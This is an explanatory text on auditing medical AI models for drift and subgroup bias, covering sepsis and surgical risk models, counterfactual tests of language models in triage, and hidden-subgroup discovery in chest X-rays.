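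### Testing a model on later years

Developers often split their patients at random into training and test groups, so both groups contain patients from every year. This hides drift. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, showed how much by training models to predict sepsis in MIMIC-IV's intensive-care patients six hours before it began. They imitated two commercial products by using the kinds of input that each one takes. One uses age and six vital signs, such as heart rate, and the other uses more than 40 items, including diagnosis codes. They trained on patients from 2008–2010 and tested on patients from that period and the three that followed. These are the AUROCs of their neural networks:

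| Inputs | Random split, all years | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and vital signs | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| More than 40 items | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same, without diagnosis codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |

With a random split, the model with the most inputs looked best. When the team trained it only on the earliest patients, it was barely better than guessing by the last period. The main cause was the switch to ICD-10, since the network had learned from ICD-9 codes that no longer appeared. Removing the codes barely lowered its score in the random split and prevented most of the later decline. The random-split models also had more patients to learn from, which explains part of their higher scores. The codes were not the only cause of decline, since the score of a simpler model, logistic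 regression, fell by about 0.08 over the same years with or without them.

Yang and colleagues also found that the sepsis label had drifted. Under the current definition, a patient has sepsis only if doctors suspected an infection, and the team inferred that suspicion from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Over the decade the hospital ordered fewer cultures, including 86% fewer of one common screening test, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Clinicians the team interviewed suggested that the hospital's mergers and new partnerships had changed its patients and routines. The definition stayed the same throughout, so an auditor who read only the data dictionary would have missed the drift.

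The models were imitations, so the figures do not measure the commercial products, and a hospital that retrained its model regularly would lose less.

### Drift in working hospitals

A well-known case of sudden drift came at the start of the pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a sepsis model built into the hospitals' record system. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. One of the health systems, the University of Michigan, paused the alerts after nurses complained.

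That share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so healthier patients stayed at home. If the only change had been fewer patients without alerts, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts. The figures show a heavier burden on nurses, but they do not prove that the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct and many of the remaining patients were very ill.

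A hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes before it can tell whether a model's accuracy has changed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tried to detect harmful changes in the data without waiting. They used records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. They first created artificial changes in the data and compared methods of detecting them, including classifiers. The best method ran old and new patients' records through the prediction model and tested whether the distribution of its outputs differed, so it ignored changes in the data that did not affect the model.

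The method found differences between age groups, between types of hospital and between patients admitted from nursing homes and from acute care, but none between the sexes. An upgrade to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage caused no detectable shift, although an auditor would worry about such a change. A change in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with lung and airway diseases. The team detected no shift from the pandemic when they compared the whole period with earlier years. They found one, in April 2020, only when they looked at 14 days at a time.

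Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever their method raised an alarm, and report an AUROC 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's during the pandemic. That figure is hard to accept because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, yet the team's model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe in detail. The detection results don't depend on this figure.

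Newer studies extend monitoring to text and images. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) covers AI scribes that draft clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Suppliers often update these products without telling the hospital. Monitors that learned their detection rule as notes arrived detected changes much faster than those with a fixed rule. After one update, the drafts became more concise, and clinicians less often had to restructure them or delete irrelevant text. For X-rays, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes an earlier system, CheXstray, that combines image metadata, the model's predictions and a numerical summary of each image into one drift score.

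Choosing the limit that triggers an alarm is still difficult. Roy and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up small changes in the performance gap between subgroups and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. On simulated patients, false alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random set of patients they generated than on the disease, so a limit that works in one hospital may fail in another.

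### The VA surgery study

Most drift studies track a model's overall performance, but Davis and colleagues also tracked the gaps between subgroups, in 1,739,666 operations on about a million veterans at VA hospitals in all 50 US states. Using operations from 2013, they trained three models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. The inputs were based on a widely used surgical risk calculator and left out race and ethnicity. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, overall and by self-reported race and sex.

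They also kept a second version of each model up to date. Software monitored the calibration and, when it worsened, either left the model alone or recalibrated it in one of several ways, adjusting the predicted risks to match recent outcomes. It did this for all patients together, as hospitals normally do. It recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

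All three original models drifted. By sex, accuracy was higher for women from the start, and the gap then grew:

| Outcome | Accuracy gap in 2013, women minus men | Original model, 2014 to 2023 | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission | 9.6 points | Widened | Stayed near its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 points | Widened | Widened about as much |

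According to the paper's discussion, updating relieved some of the pneumonia drift, but the effect was not significant in the paper's own test. Few patients have any of these complications, so accuracy here mostly reflects specificity. But sensitivity in 2013 was 14 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model.

The readmission model's overall performance drifted, but its gaps between racial groups were stable. The pneumonia model's accuracy and specificity fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved the results for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

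Calibration gaps sometimes narrowed instead. The pneumonia model improved on a fairness measure over the decade, but only because its predicted risks got worse for men while staying about as good for women. Recalibration helped men more, which is unsurprising when men had ten times as many operations, and the gap came back. An auditor who tracks gaps should therefore also track each subgroup's own figures. Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and calibration, but its sensitivity fell below the 2013 level, so it missed a larger share of readmissions.

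The team compared only Black and White patients, because the other groups were too small once divided into quarters. From 2014 to 2023, the data included 19,688 operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 11,396 on Native American patients. At the average rate, that is about 12 and 7 cases of pneumonia a quarter. Grouping the data by year would have given roughly 46 and 27 cases, still few but enough to detect a very large change. The study is also exploratory. It tested many trends without formally correcting for how many it tested, though the team used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. Its patients were 91% male.

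### How a fair model becomes unfair

A model can become unfair even though nobody has changed it and it recognises the disease as well as ever. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what happens when a condition becomes more common in one group than in another. They assume that within each group, patients with the condition look the same in the data as before, and so do patients without it. Sensitivity and specificity in each group then stay fixed, but two other quantities move:

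share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

share of flagged patients who have the condition = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ share flagged

Suppose that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of equal size, and that 10% of each group has the condition when the developer tests it. The condition then becomes twice as common in group B:

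| | Group A, then and now | Group B, then | Group B, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share flagged | 17% | 17% | 24% |
| Flagged patients who have the condition | 47% | 47% | 67% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 patients | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The model is still fair if the hospital defines fairness as equal sensitivity and specificity, but not if fairness means flagging equal shares of each group or a flag meaning the same thing for everyone. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can't flag equal shares both before and after such a change unless the changes in the two groups balance exactly.

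The predicted risks cause the most direct harm. A patient in group B whom the model gives a 30% risk now has a true risk of 49%, because the higher prevalence multiplies the odds by 2.25. Recalibrating for everyone at once would turn a prediction of 30% into about 41% for both groups, which is too low for group B and too high for group A, whose predictions had been right. This is one way the updates in the VA study could have helped one subgroup and harmed another.

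Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating the new prevalence in each group from the model's outputs, without waiting for outcomes, and then setting separate thresholds. On simulated data, this cut the difference between groups in the share flagged from 11 percentage points to 2, but widened the gap in error rates from about 3 points to 15. Clinicians will seldom want that trade, since a group with more disease should get more flags. Correcting the predicted risks is the more useful part of the method for a hospital. They also tested the method on three real datasets, on income, reoffending and medical spending, but created the changes in prevalence themselves, so these tests don't show how well it works after a real change in a hospital's patients.

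Its main assumption also often fails in medicine. If prevalence rises because doctors start finding milder cases, patients with the condition no longer look the same, and sensitivity changes too. The VA results can't be due to prevalence alone, because specificity fell in every subgroup compared. The patients had become sicker, or doctors had recorded more of their illnesses. Kidney failure was recorded in 11.5% of surgical cases in 2013 and 14.6% in the following decade.

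Gaps between patient groups can reverse over time as well as grow. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026), a model that predicts which children are too short for their age performed better for urban children in its development data, but better for rural children in the 2018 and 2022 surveys. A hospital that had corrected for the first gap would have made the second one worse.

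### Dates in the chest X-ray dataset

The X-ray dataset gives only the overall collection period, 2012 to 2018. The auditor asks the hospital for the year and scanner of each image, which the original files usually contain, and for the dates when it changed equipment or labelling software. The auditor then counts each subgroup by year. If the ward where most of the oldest patients stay got a new scanner in 2016, a change in the model's errors that year could come from the scanner, the patients or both.

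The auditor then trains a model on images from 2012 to 2016 and tests it on those from 2017 and 2018. If cases are spread evenly over the years, the test set has about 286, enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 3.5 points. Training on 2012 to 2014 and testing on each later year shows how quickly performance falls as the data age. The series covers a gap of only four years, but the hospital's gap will be at least nine. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly combine models from earlier years with a small amount of current data to get a range of plausible future models, then build one that should perform well across that range.

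A small recent sample is more useful than any projection. X-rays of about 700 adults, taken in 2026 and labelled by radiologists, would include about 35 cases, enough to show a large fall in overall sensitivity. Only about two of those cases would be in patients aged 85 or over, the group in which the model already misses almost half of cases, so the hospital would have to collect extra images from these patients.

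## Checking income, insurance, language, place and combined groups

Few hospitals ask patients what they earn, and many datasets also lack fields for housing, language and disability. To check these attributes, an auditor usually needs a recorded field that correlates with the missing one.

### What can stand in for a missing field

| Attribute | Field or substitute | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
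| Income | Insurance type, or the average income of the patient's neighbourhood | Rich and poor people can share an insurer or a street |
| Insurance | Billing records | Patients change insurer, and some types mostly reflect age |
| Housing | A shelter's address, or a diagnosis code for homelessness | Staff seldom enter the code, and housing can change between visits |
| Language | Preferred language, or interpreter bookings | Relatives often interpret, which leaves no booking |
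| Disability | Diagnosis codes, or having the X-ray lying down | A code gives the condition, not what the patient can do, and very ill people also lie down |
| Rural residence | Postcode | Privacy rules shorten it, so one code can cover both town and countryside |
| Country | The hospital's location | Hospitals also treat migrants and visitors |

A substitute measure usually makes a gap look smaller because it mixes the groups, as ethnicity does when it stands in for skin tone. If the auditor uses a neighbourhood's average income in place of the patient's own, the neighbourhood itself may also affect the result, for example if its only clinic has an old scanner. The auditor should therefore report a gap between neighbourhoods, not between income groups.

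Little has been published on several of these attributes. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies and found that race, ethnicity and gender were the most common subjects. They cite two studies of socioeconomic status, one of language and one of disability. An auditor who checks disability therefore has almost no published error rates for comparison. The best lead for the chest X-ray model is the patient's position during the X-ray, which is already on the auditor's list.

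### Insurance in the 2021 chest X-ray study

The best-known evidence on insurance comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three together (707,626 images). The models received only the images. They measured how often each model marked a diseased patient's X-ray as "no finding", because a hospital that used the model to sort patients would send those people to the back of the queue.

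Only MIMIC-CXR had data on race and insurance, which the team added by linking it to MIMIC-IV. There, the model missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The miss rate was even higher for some combined groups. It was higher for Hispanic women than for White women, and highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the model did not consistently do worst on the smallest combined groups.

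The team used insurance as a rough guide to income. The field had three values: Medicare (46% of images), Medicaid (9%) and "Other" (45%), which mixes people of very different incomes. The team left Medicare out of the results because it mostly covers older people, so any gap could be due to age. About 100,000 X-rays had no race or insurance data, because the records included these details only for patients admitted to intensive care. The Medicaid result therefore comes from patients who were at some point very ill.

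The pattern also differed between hospitals. In ChestX-ray14, the highest miss rates were in men and in patients over 80. The team suggests two possible reasons. The test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the hospital that supplied the images admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

### Where the patients live

A year earlier, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, had examined which US states supplied the patients used to train diagnostic algorithms in studies from 2015 to 2019. Of 74 studies, 56 had at least one group of patients whose location they could identify. California supplied patients to 22 of the 56, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14. No other state supplied patients to more than five studies, and 34 states supplied none. According to Stanford HAI, 71% of the studies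 used data from at least one of the three leading states, which have about a fifth of the US population, and about 60% used data only from those three.

The count shows that the data came from a narrow range of states, but it doesn't show whether models make errors on patients from the missing states, because the team did not test any model on them. The team also gave a study of 100 patients the same weight as one of 100,000.

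Later reviews have found that patients are similarly concentrated in a few countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) covers 171 studies, of which 164 reported where the patients lived. The patients came from China in 47 of these and from the United States in 31. High-income and upper-middle-income countries accounted for 95.1%, and low-income countries for none. Within China and the United States, most patients came from affluent regions or cities, so a dataset labelled "China" may contain few rural patients. Country is often the only information about who the patients were. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025), a review of 390 clinical models, found that 84% of the studies gave no breakdown by ethnicity.

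An auditor with data from several hospitals can check for errors linked to place by leaving one hospital out of training, testing the model on that hospital's patients, and repeating this for each hospital. This shows how much accuracy falls at a new site, but not whether the cause is the patients, the scanners or the way staff record disease.

### A model compared with radiologists

If a model misses more disease in one group, the disease may be harder to see in that group's X-rays. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* by comparing a model with radiologists on the same images. The model, CheXzero, is a vision-language model that learned by matching MIMIC-CXR's X-rays with their reports. It was trained without disease labels, so mistakes by labelling software could not have directly caused a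 gap between groups.

The team used 666 X-rays from CheXpert that three radiologists had also read. They compared the miss rates of women with men, patients aged 80 or over with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with White patients, and Black women with White men. The model detected disease about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on three findings, including fluid around the lungs. But its miss rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' did on all three findings, especially for the combined groups. Harder images alone cannot explain this, because the radiologists read the same X-rays.

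The size of the difference is less certain than the paper's P values suggest. One of them is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is implausible for 666 images and three radiologists. The team estimated uncertainty by resampling the X-rays 1,000 times, and the P values probably come from treating those resamples as independent observations. Some results on other datasets also look unstable. In PadChest, the miss rate differed by more than 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and the oldest patients for 45 of 48 findings. The gap was 100 points for one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, but only 163 images showed that tube, so one of the two age groups may have had very few.

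The comparison covered only sex, age and race. It supports the 2021 findings on those attributes and on Black women, but it doesn't test whether models still miss more disease in patients on Medicaid.

### Identical cases with different labels

An auditor testing a language model can change one fact about the patient and keep the illness the same. In April 2025, Omar and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of a case.

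The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled as low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ were more likely to be sent for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that LGBTQIA+ groups got recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as other groups, and that the patterns remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

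An audit limited to age, race and sex would have missed the effects of income, housing and sexual orientation. Every version of a case had the same symptoms, so differences in illness cannot explain these effects. This is strong evidence against checking only a short list of patient characteristics.

The experiment does not show whether the training data caused these patterns or, if so, what was wrong with the data. Omar and colleagues tested finished models and did not count the low-income patients in the models' training text. A model could have learned the patterns from medical records, other writing, or later training on how to answer questions, so adding records of low-income patients might not remove them. The test measured changes in recommendations, not harm to patients, and real patients' notes seldom state income so directly.

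Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, used a similar design with ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The models gave each of 352 children's emergency visits an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. One model was so erratic that it gave the same answer in all five repeat runs for only 4% of the visits, so the team dropped it. The researchers then added one phrase at a time to the notes, while the prompt told the models to ignore such facts. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the phrases changed the answer this often:

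| Phrase added to the notes | Made less urgent | Made more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |

Mentions of stable and unstable housing each changed about 18% of the answers, but in opposite directions, so an auditor who counted only changes would miss the difference. Signs of poverty usually led this model to rate a child as more urgent, and signs of comfort led it to rate a child as less urgent, so better-off children risked a longer wait. Even "speaks English" changed 19% of the answers, which suggests that part of the effect comes from adding any phrase at all. The fairest comparison is therefore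 between two phrases about the same attribute.

When Aljohani and colleagues trained the same model further on triage cases, the share of answers that changed across all the phrases fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. Some effects remained. A rural address led the model to rate a child as more urgent in 5.1% of visits, compared with 2.6% for an urban address. That may not be bias, since a child who lives far from specialist care can have a good reason to be seen sooner.

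Checking only race and sex can miss bias against other patient groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, varied only those two attributes in cases of patients in pain. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. The result is weaker for opioid decisions, where their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews also describe an audit of emergency triage that found harmful changes in priority for homeless patients but none linked to race, language or insurance, so a check of race alone would have missed the problem.

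The attributes that matter also vary between models and countries. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese language models and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance had the strongest effects, while education had a weaker effect.

### How quickly combined groups run out of patients

Suppose the X-ray hospital now supplies each patient's insurance type from its billing records. With 5 age bands, 6 ethnic groups, 2 sexes and 4 insurance types, the dataset has 5 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 240 combined groups, or cells. Its 20,000 patients average about 83 per cell, and its 1,000 cases about 4. Even if the model found all 4 cases in a cell, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 51% to 100%.

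Real patients don't spread evenly, which makes the problem worse. The 15 cases in patients aged 85 or over could fall into any of 48 cells, so at least 33 of those cells have no cases. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 points takes 35 cases per cell. Even if cases spread perfectly evenly, reaching that number in every cell would require 8,400 cases from about 168,000 patients, which would take 59 years to collect at this hospital's rate.

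Combined groups are still worth checking because a pattern can reverse within them. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2026), in *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance*, describe a US intensive-care database in which 9.8% of White patients and 9.4% of Asian patients died. Among patients admitted with cardiac arrest, the rates were 21% for White patients and 41% for Asian patients. A model that learned only the overall rates would badly underestimate the risk for Asian patients with cardiac arrest. But the 41% comes from only 11 deaths among 27 patients, with an interval of about 25% to 59%.

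### Testing combinations, and what each method costs

Choosing a few combinations before seeing any results takes the least work. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), another audit of language models in triage, chose 12 in advance by combining two sexes with six racial groups. For the X-ray model, the auditor might choose patients aged 85 or over who had the X-ray lying down, and uninsured patients who needed an interpreter. Both combine attributes that the auditor had already listed with a reason. However, the auditor will miss any failure that nobody expected.

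Testing attributes in pairs is a compromise. The four attributes make 104 pairs of values, such as "over 85 and uninsured", with an average of 33 to 125 cases per pair, depending on which two attributes are paired. Testing pairs would still miss a failure that appears only when three attributes are combined.

Some auditors instead set a minimum group size, which can exclude a group they need to examine. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups with 15 or fewer members. If the X-ray auditor applied that limit to cases, the results would leave out patients aged 85 or over, who had exactly 15 cases.

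Another method is to pool information across cells. Instead of estimating 240 separate miss rates, the auditor can fit one model to all the cases:

log odds of a miss = baseline + age effect + ethnic group effect + sex effect + insurance effect

The formula needs only 14 numbers, and patients in every cell help to estimate them, but it assumes that each attribute has the same effect whatever the patient's other attributes are. If the model fails only for uninsured patients over 85, the formula will spread that failure thinly over all uninsured patients and everyone over 85.

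The auditor can relax the assumption by adding a separate term for each cell and shrinking it towards zero, as with the small ethnic groups earlier. But with only about 4 cases in a cell, the formula's prediction would usually outweigh the cell's own results, so a real failure could look milder than it is.

Xu and colleagues explain how this kind of pulling can bias an estimate. A common approach fits a model to the large group, then estimates how the small group differs from it. Shrinkage moves that difference towards zero, and any error in the first model carries over into the second step. Their method corrects for both problems, and it reduced the bias substantially in simulations. It also found differences between Asian and White patients in the intensive-care data that the standard methods missed. But the estimates are still less certain when the small group has fewer patients.

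The auditor also has to correct for the number of tests. In a model with no gaps, testing 240 cells at the usual 5% level would produce about 12 false alarms. Bonferroni, the strictest common correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.02%. If the model really misses one case in ten everywhere, it would miss at least 3 of the 4 cases in an average cell 0.37% of the time, and all 4 only 0.01% of the time. With this correction, the auditor could therefore confirm a failure in an average cell only if the model missed every case. If the auditor tested only three combinations, chosen in advance, the limit would be 1.7%, and missing 3 of the 4 cases would be enough to confirm a failure.

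A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The auditor ranks the 240 P values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank ÷ 240 × 5%. Gaps with that P value or a smaller one count as findings. This detects more real failures, but a few of the reported gaps may be due to chance.

### When the patients are sicker or arrive later

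A common objection to this kind of audit is that some gaps come from how ill the patients are, or how late they reach care, and would appear with any model. The objection is sometimes right. In an invented example, a model screens 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 100 | 600 |
| Missed by the model | 30 (30%) | 90 (15%) |
| Healthy patients cleared | 855 | 320 |
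| Cleared patients who are ill | 30 of 885 (3%) | 90 of 410 (22%) |

The model misses twice as large a share of disease in younger patients as in older ones, but a younger patient whom it clears is far less likely to be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data. When they measured how often cleared patients were ill, the results tended to favour women over men and younger patients over older ones, because fewer people in those groups had disease. They argue that a higher miss rate still puts a group at a disadvantage, whatever causes it. That is convincing for a tool that decides who waits, because a sick young patient whom it misses waits longer even if few young patients are sick.

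An auditor can sometimes estimate how much of a performance gap comes from differences between patient groups. In *One Size Fits None* (2025), Roller, Hahn and colleagues tested a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Its AUPRC, which tends to fall when deaths are rarer, was 0.61 overall, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. About 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. If the model had separated deaths from survivors equally well in both groups, the lower death rate would have reduced the score to no less than about 0.51, so it explains at most about two-thirds of the drop to 0.45. AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate, was also lower for Black patients, at 0.86 compared with 0.89 overall. The figure for Black women is less certain, because Black patients of both sexes were only 9% of the dataset.

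Late arrival can also hide a gap, because advanced disease is easier to see. Suppose that the model detects disease in insured and uninsured patients as follows:

| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cases found | 240 of 250 (96%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Early cases found | 200 of 250 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All cases found | 440 of 500 (88%) | 88 of 100 (88%) |

Overall sensitivity is identical, but the model finds a much smaller share of early cases in uninsured patients. The auditor would see this only by splitting the cases by stage. With 20 early cases, the interval for the 60% runs from 39% to 78%, so confirming the gap would take a larger test. Reporting only the results by stage would hide the fact that four-fifths of the uninsured patients arrived with advanced disease.

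None of these comparisons works if doctors missed more disease in poorer patients. The dataset would then label the patients they missed as healthy, and a model that missed the same disease would appear to be right. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise this possibility about their own labels. To check for it, the hospital can ask radiologists to reread a sample of X-rays from each insurance group without telling them which group each patient is in.

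## Searching for failing groups that no metadata field names

The checks so far rely on a recorded field or a substitute for one. A model can also fail on a hidden subgroup, meaning patients or images that no metadata field identifies. For example, few chest X-ray datasets record who has a pacemaker, so an auditor usually can't check whether a model fails for those patients. Software can search for such subgroups by sorting the images into groups, but part of any gap it finds may come from the sorting.

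### Shortcuts in the image

Many hidden subgroups come from shortcuts, which are features that accompany a label in the dataset but are not signs of the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list rulers and dark corners in photographs of skin lesions, and markers on X-rays that show where in the hospital staff took the image. A marker from intensive care helps a model guess pneumonia because pneumonia is common there.

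The best-studied shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). A model trained to find a pneumothorax can learn to find the tube instead. In one experiment in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a model had an AUROC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. Doctors have already diagnosed the patients with drains, so the model does worse on the group that includes undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

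A shortcut can also cause what looks like a demographic gap. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (*Slicing Through Bias*, 2024) studied pneumothorax models that performed differently for men and women. Earlier researchers had trained on equal numbers of each, but the gap remained. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a chest drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When the team tested the model on men and women with equal rates of drains, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

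The X-ray beam usually passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA) in patients who can stand, and from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP) in patients in bed. The AP view magnifies the heart's shadow, which makes an enlarged heart harder to judge.

### How the search works

Subgroup discovery sorts images into clusters of similar ones without using any metadata, then measures how well the model does on each cluster. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a simplified version of an existing method called DOMINO. It has five steps:

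1. Run the model under audit on a set of images and keep its predicted probability for each one.
2. Use a second, general-purpose model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. The team used CLIP, which learned from ordinary pictures and their captions, and then shortened the lists with a standard statistical technique.
3. Group the images whose lists and predictions are both similar.
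4. Calculate accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC in each cluster.
5. Compare each cluster's metadata with everyone else's, to find out what its images have in common.

In the third step, the probability that an image belongs to a cluster depends on three things:

P(cluster | image) ∝ cluster's share of images × fit of the image's list × (fit of its prediction)^γ

Each "fit" is higher when the image resembles the others in the cluster. The exponent γ sets how much the model's prediction counts. If a prediction fits one cluster twice as well as another, γ = 10 turns that factor of 2 into 1,024. In an earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that raising γ widened the performance gaps between clusters but eventually made the images within each cluster less alike. They chose values just before that happened,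 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for skin lesions.

DOMINO originally used the true labels as well, but Bissoto and colleagues removed them so that a hospital can assign new patients to clusters before knowing their diagnoses.

To test the method on a problem with a known answer, the team added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a fake hospital tag, and made both more common on images of enlarged hearts. The clusters separated all four combinations of marks. An audit that checked only for the lines missed a much larger gap caused by the tags. The method can find a strong shortcut that nobody has recorded, although real ones may be fainter.

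### The October 2026 chest X-ray study

Bissoto and colleagues then applied the method to the 223,228 real images in CheXpert Plus, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. They trained the model on 80% of the images, fitted the clusters on another 10% and measured performance on the remaining 22,281. They fixed the number of clusters at 15 and compared the clusters with 17 groups taken from the metadata, such as women, patients over 60 and images taken from the side.

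| | 17 metadata groups | 15 discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Images in each group | 711 to 18,894 | 223 to 4,354 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 8 | 11 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | 6 | 7 |

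These ranges come from the paper's main text. Its abstract gives the clusters' highest accuracy as 90%, and in its detailed results a few metadata groups are slightly above the ranges in the table.

The team next looked for metadata that described each cluster. A link had to be statistically significant and have an effect size of at least 0.3. For categories such as sex, they measured the effect size with Cohen's h:

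h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the category's share of the cluster and p₂ is its share of all the other images. If a category makes up 35% of the other images, it has to make up about 50% of the cluster to count.

The clusters were most strongly linked to how staff took the image. Side and frontal views mostly fell into different clusters, as did PA and AP images. Several clusters were also linked to support devices, such as tubes and lines, and fewer to demographics. Sex had a mild link with five clusters, and Pacific Islanders were the only ethnic group with a significant link to any cluster. Of the 12 other findings that CheXpert labels, such as fluid in the lungs, only three had significant links.

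Seven of the 15 clusters remained partly or wholly unexplained, with "unknown" in their descriptions. One of these, A6, had no strong link to anything in the metadata. The team described two clusters identically, as support devices plus something unknown, but their sensitivities were 39% and 15%. Even the metadata in CheXpert Plus does not record what separates them.

One cluster with low accuracy, A10, contained many images showing pacemakers. The team noticed them by eye and confirmed the link using 200 test images that other researchers had annotated. Retraining the model to improve on A10 raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, that rise could be due to chance.

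### How much of the gap comes from the method

The largest gap in the study was in cluster A5, where accuracy was 61%. The model flagged about 98% of the images in A5 as showing an enlarged heart. When a model flags almost everyone in a group, its accuracy there is close to the share of flags that are correct.

The model's overall results show what to expect from such a group. Its 47% sensitivity, 94% specificity and 87% accuracy imply that about 15% of the test images have the label. About 58% of the model's flags are therefore correct, as are about 91% of its decisions not to flag an image. Rounding in the published figures could change the 58% by about 6 percentage points.

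| How the test images are divided | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata groups | 80% | 94% |
| Discovered clusters | 61% | 92% |
| Flagged and not flagged | About 58% | About 91% |
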